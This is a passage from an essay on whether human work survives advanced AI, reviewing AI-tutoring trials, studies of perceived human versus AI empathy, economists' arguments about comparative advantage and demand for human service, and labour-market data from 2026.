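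Tutoring looks even less likely to remain human work. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student studied one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a well-run interactive class. The median learning gain with the AI tutor was more than twice as large, and students typically spent less time on the lesson. But the experiment covered only two lessons, and the course's teachers had given the tutor worked solutions to guide it. The experiment also compared the AI tutor with a class rather than with a good private tutor, who would be harder to outperform.

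Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi compared AI and human tutoring in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who got stuck on a maths question chatted either with a human tutor or with Google's model, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. The tutors approved about 76 per cent of the model's drafts with little or no change. Pupils who had the model's help then solved 66.2 per cent of first problems on the next topic, against 60.7 per cent for those who had a human tutor alone. The trial was small, as was the difference, and the model still needed a human tutor. But that tutor was mostly checking messages, and a school would need fewer people to do that than to teach every pupil directly.

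Russell expects a great deal from AI tutors. He told Manyika that even fairly simple ones had proved very effective. In July 2023 he told the Guardian that AI might deliver a pretty high quality of education to every child in the world by the end of the decade, as Fox News reported. Business Insider (2023) reports that he called fears of fewer teachers, or even none, "reasonable". Yet he also lists tutoring among the jobs for people to move into, and the title of mooc.global's *Teachers’ work may change but we will always need them* comes from a UNESCO interview with him. The two positions are compatible if the machine explains fractions while a person notices that the child has stopped trying and persuades her to start again. The person would still have a real job, but it would differ from most of what schools now pay teachers to do.

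### The same words from a person

Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people value having a human helper, apart from the quality of the help, by keeping the help the same and changing only who seemed to give it. In the nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply that AI had written. Those who were told that a human had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who believed it came from AI.

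The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This fits Russell's remark to Manyika, since the words were equally good in both cases and only the sense that someone meant them changed. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that their human correspondent had used AI. A life coach who reads out a machine's excellent advice may therefore lose part of what the client is paying for. Clients cannot easily tell who wrote a text message, which may be a commercial reason to meet them in person.

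Being human does not always outweigh being good at the job, though. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people across four experiments to compare replies written by AI and by humans. The raters found the AI's replies more compassionate, even when the humans were trained crisis responders and even when the raters knew who had written each reply. They were judging replies to somebody else's troubles, and a person in distress might judge differently. The two sets of results are still compatible, because people may rate a reply lower when they know a machine wrote it and yet prefer it to a clumsier one from a human.

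In all these experiments the participants gave ratings or made choices without paying a therapist's fee. At £60 a week, a human therapist costs £3,120 a year, while a chatbot at £20 a month costs £240. If the two were equally effective, a client would have to value the human presence at nearly £2,900 a year to choose the therapist. Many people might pay that much in a rich economy where machines have made everything else cheap. Someone who has just lost a job to a machine may prefer the therapist but choose the chatbot because it costs less.

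## Where economists agree with Russell and where they part

No economist seems to have published a direct reply to the lecture. The companion programme, BBC Radio 4's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, came closest. Its notes describe some economists as fearing widespread unemployment, or skilled workers pushed into less skilled jobs, and others as hoping for more leisure. Both groups expected machines to do much of our work but disagreed about whether that would be bad. Economists have since written a good deal on the questions Russell raised.

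### Machines that are better at everything

Daniel Susskind, who led the World Economic Forum project with Russell, is probably the economist closest to his position. He uses the term "task encroachment" for machines gradually taking over more of the tasks people do, and he distrusts every attempt to name a task they will never take over. In 2025 he asked what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. That is a stronger assumption than Russell's general-purpose AI, because it also covers physical work. Susskind still concluded that some work would remain, because of three limits on automation.

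Susskind calls one of them the general equilibrium limit, because it appears once prices and wages throughout the economy have adjusted. It rests on comparative advantage, which means being the producer who gives up least by doing a task, even if another producer is better at every task. Susskind's example is the footballer Lionel Messi. Suppose Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. He still shouldn't knit for a living, because every hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's income. A slower knitter gives up far less and should do the knitting instead. In the same way, an economy with a limited number of machines would use them where they add most and leave other tasks to people.

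This shows that people would have something to do, but not that they could live on the pay. Suppose, in an example that is not Susskind's, that a machine rents for $5 an hour and sews shirts ten times as fast as a person. It can do an hour's worth of human sewing for 50 cents, so no employer will pay a person more than 50 cents an hour to sew unless customers pay extra for shirts sewn by hand. If the same machine cuts hedges only twice as fast as a person, the person's best option is to cut hedges, where their disadvantage is smallest, but even that pays at most $2.50 an hour.

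The most a person can earn in such a job is the machine's hourly rent divided by the number of people whose work it does. If chips and electricity are scarce, the rent may be high. At $500 an hour, the sewing wage could reach $50. But as machines become cheaper and faster, the maximum falls. Russell's twins work for nothing, so in his thought experiment the maximum wage is zero in every job. Comparative advantage protects workers only while machines are scarce. Messi leaves the knitting to others because there is only one of him. If a club could hire a second Messi for almost nothing, one could play while the other knitted.

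Cheap goods would reduce the harm to workers. With 50 cents, our worker can buy six minutes of the machine's time, enough to sew as many shirts as the worker could in an hour. But the worker also has to pay rent, and shirts require cotton, which takes land to grow. Russell expects land to become relatively more expensive.

Susskind accepts that having tasks to do does not guarantee a living. In his earlier models, wages can fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Workers do better in a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, provided that the economy keeps creating new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage, but no economic law guarantees that it will.

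People may also prefer to have a human do the work, which Susskind calls the preference limit. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and human players probably now add nothing to a good chess program. Yet by 2022 chess was more popular than it had been for fifty years, because people enjoy seeing what another person can do. Very few people make a living from it, however.

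Russell's proposal depends most on people's preference for empathy. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. Machines are often better than people at recognising emotions, but he sees no progress at all towards machines that share them, which he thinks would require consciousness. Russell made much the same point to Manyika. A dying patient, for instance, may well want somebody who shares the feeling. But Susskind also thinks professionals overestimate how much of their work depends on empathy. Accountants used to sit down with their clients, and many clients turned out to want only a completed tax return. Even people who prefer a human may choose a machine if it is good enough. Few patients, for example, would insist on a human doctor whose diagnoses were much worse.

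The moral limit concerns work that we think a person ought to do no matter how well a machine could do it, such as sentencing a criminal. If people want human judges only because they explain their decisions better, a machine that gave better explanations would remove that reason. The limit is much firmer for people who think only a person may judge another person, whatever the results. But it would protect few jobs, because a country needs far fewer judges than shop assistants.

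In his London lecture *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) distinguished two kinds of technological unemployment. Frictional unemployment occurs when there are enough jobs, but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place or don't want that kind of work. Structural unemployment occurs when there is not enough work. Russell's truck driver who cannot easily become a carer faces the frictional kind, while everyone in the world of the twins faces the structural kind. Susskind considers structural unemployment possible but not inevitable, and imagines it arriving as a gradual "withering" of demand for human work. He also points out that people who worried about this before repeatedly underestimated how far machines raise demand for workers in the tasks that remain.

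### Will people pay for a human being?

Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, is more hopeful about demand. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, he points to jobs he thinks machines could have taken long ago. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, although the player piano, which needs nobody who can play, dates from 1895. The United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. Some restaurants have let diners order and pay on a tablet since 2013, yet about 1.9 million Americans still wait at tables, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1 per cent over a decade. Ozimek also thinks demand for human service rises with income, since the most expensive restaurants often have the most people serving each table.

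A reader who commented on the essay found a weakness in the musician example. Since 1900 the American population has grown more than four and a half times, but the number of musicians only about two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many musicians per head. The waiter example is also weaker than it looks, because a tablet can take an order and a payment but somebody still has to carry the food. Ozimek's examples show that a cheap machine won't necessarily eliminate an occupation, but they are weaker evidence about a machine that could do the whole job.

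Ozimek concedes that competition with AI could reduce the value of many people's work below the lowest wage they would accept. He proposes a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up low pay. This would suit Russell, who wants people to go on earning, but the less employers pay, the more the subsidy resembles a basic income that people must work to receive. To raise our shirt-maker's pay from 50 cents to $15 an hour, the government would have to add $14.50.

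In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas suggests that demand for human service might grow a great deal as people get richer. He expects rising wealth to favour what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Overall, the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

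Imas thinks this demand is hard to satisfy because we want things other people can't have. Such wants are among Keynes's relative needs. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Exclusivity raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent, but of an AI-generated print by only 21 per cent. Buyers evidently cared who had made the print. But Russell's service economy can't easily rely on exclusivity, because it would have to sell human attention to almost everybody.

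According to Imas, education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. This figure probably overstates the demand for human workers as such, because many of these people have jobs only because no machine can yet do the work. For example, a patient may be happy for a robot to empty the bedpan while still valuing a nurse's company.

Philip Trammell, another economist, raised an objection in a comment on Imas's essay. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers and craftsmanship since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet we spend almost none of our income on human performers, probably because inventors kept giving us other things to buy. Imas thinks performers are too narrow a test, because his relational sector also includes teachers, therapists and nurses. But he accepts that workers'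 share of national income may fall.

Average pay can rise even if labour's share of national income falls. Suppose that national income grows tenfold, as in Russell's estimate for general-purpose AI, while the number of workers stays the same. If labour's share falls from a half to a tenth, average pay doubles, but if it falls to a hundredth, average pay drops by four-fifths. Imas's argument makes so large a fall seem less likely, but we can't infer where the share would stop falling from how rich people spend today, because they don't yet have the products that AI might bring.

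Even if people spend a lot on human service overall, pay also depends on how scarce the workers are, as with Russell's babysitter and surgeon. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. Both prevent collisions, but a guard needs one to three days' training and typically earns about $40,000 a year, while a controller needs years of training and earns about $145,000.

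Ride-hailing apps made driving an easier occupation to enter, because drivers no longer needed to know the streets. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, and their earnings fell relative to the average. Care workers' relative earnings could also fall if millions of people moved into care work after losing other jobs.

### Choosing what to build

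Russell mostly asks how society should prepare for machines that can do our work, while Acemoglu and colleagues question why companies should concentrate on building such machines at all. They want more "pro-worker" AI, meaning AI that makes human skills more valuable. Their position resembles the World Economic Forum project's vision of human-centric AI.

They distinguish five kinds of technology. The first helps people work faster, as an electric cable stripper does for electricians. The second improves a machine they already use, such as a better stripper. Either may raise electricians' pay, or may lower it because cheaper installation can bring down the price of their work. The third automates a task, so a robot that lays cable by itself makes electricians' expertise in laying cable obsolete. The fourth creates new work that requires new expertise, as fibre optics did. The fifth lets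 less expert workers do what only experts could do before. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can measure blood oxygen without a laboratory, which is good for technicians but may reduce the demand for specialists.

Acemoglu and colleagues say that only the creation of new tasks reliably helps workers, and they consider it the main reason automation has not already pushed labour's share of income towards zero. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks do not always keep pace with automation. Between 1981 and 2016, labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent.

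Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies may automate too much. A firm that depends on workers with rare knowledge has to share its profits with them, so its managers may prefer a machine even if it makes the firm less productive overall. Many AI developers also see surpassing people at everything as the highest goal of their field. Yet similar software can serve different purposes. One app coaches cleaners with disabilities through their tasks, while Amazon's Flex app monitors delivery drivers and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps differ little in their technology.

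Their proposals include changes to the tax system, which now favours investment in automation, and public funding for tools that help teachers and health workers. One such tool would use short quizzes to work out what each pupil finds difficult and suggest how to divide the class into small groups. A school that taught this way might then want more teachers. The economists and Russell could work together on this, since he also wants public investment to make carers and tutors more effective.

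There is little evidence yet that such tools raise wages. An AI assistant for electricians and engineers, developed by Schneider Electric, reportedly halved the time engineers took to complete maintenance reports, but Acemoglu and colleagues had no data on pay. Their case also depends on AI remaining unreliable. They argue that an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes because an expert checks them, whereas an automatic system has to be nearly flawless. In February 2026 they doubted that AI would soon be able to outperform people at most work. If general-purpose AI arrives, governments would have to restrict its use permanently to keep the new tasks for people.

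Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, worries more about AI that is not good enough. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), he argues that the slowest necessary step sets the pace of a process. In a minute, a computer can run a statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly as fast, because the other steps in research still take time. Workers who are good at the slow steps can earn a lot. Jones therefore hopes that AI will be excellent at whatever it takes over, so that its products become very cheap. He most fears a call centre where the AI is slightly cheaper than the staff but worse at the work, so workers lose their jobs and customers gain nothing.

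Jones's argument is a useful correction to the idea that better AI is always worse for workers. But a bottleneck raises wages only if labour is the scarce input. If a project is waiting for a power station, the station's owner gets the money. Jones sees nothing in history to suggest that machines could suddenly replace all labour, but says that if they did, output would be enormous and the problem would become "entirely an issue of equity and access". On that point he agrees with Russell, who also turned to redistribution.

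### The labour market in late 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States, but young people in some occupations are finding it harder to get jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records up to June 2026 from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

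The 19 per cent gap shrinks when the researchers take education into account, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* therefore treats the figures as an early warning and not as proof that AI caused the decline, so the 19 per cent is not an estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in official survey data. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader measure did not increase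 significantly either. The two studies could both be correct, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café instead contributes to the gap in the payroll study but is not unemployed.

The pattern is similar in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since the end of 2022, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In the United States, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI may be slowing recruitment rather than raising unemployment. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear effect on employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

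Slower hiring is consistent with Russell's worry that automation will happen faster than workers can retrain, since employers can stop recruiting juniors long before they replace experienced staff. But an ordinary technology that removed some junior posts and later created others would slow hiring in much the same way. None of these studies can test the argument about the twins, because the AI that employers were using could not yet do everything people can do.

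Health care, one of the fields where Russell hopes people will find work, is still growing, but more slowly. According to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026), it added 17,000 American jobs in November 2026, compared with an average of 30,000 a month over the previous year. The economy as a whole lost 6,000 jobs that month, but unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, so there was little sign of workers overall running out of jobs. The health-care total includes surgeons and billing clerks as well as carers, and it does not show their pay. Across the whole economy, average hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent over the year while inflation was close to 4 per cent, so an hour's work bought slightly less than before.
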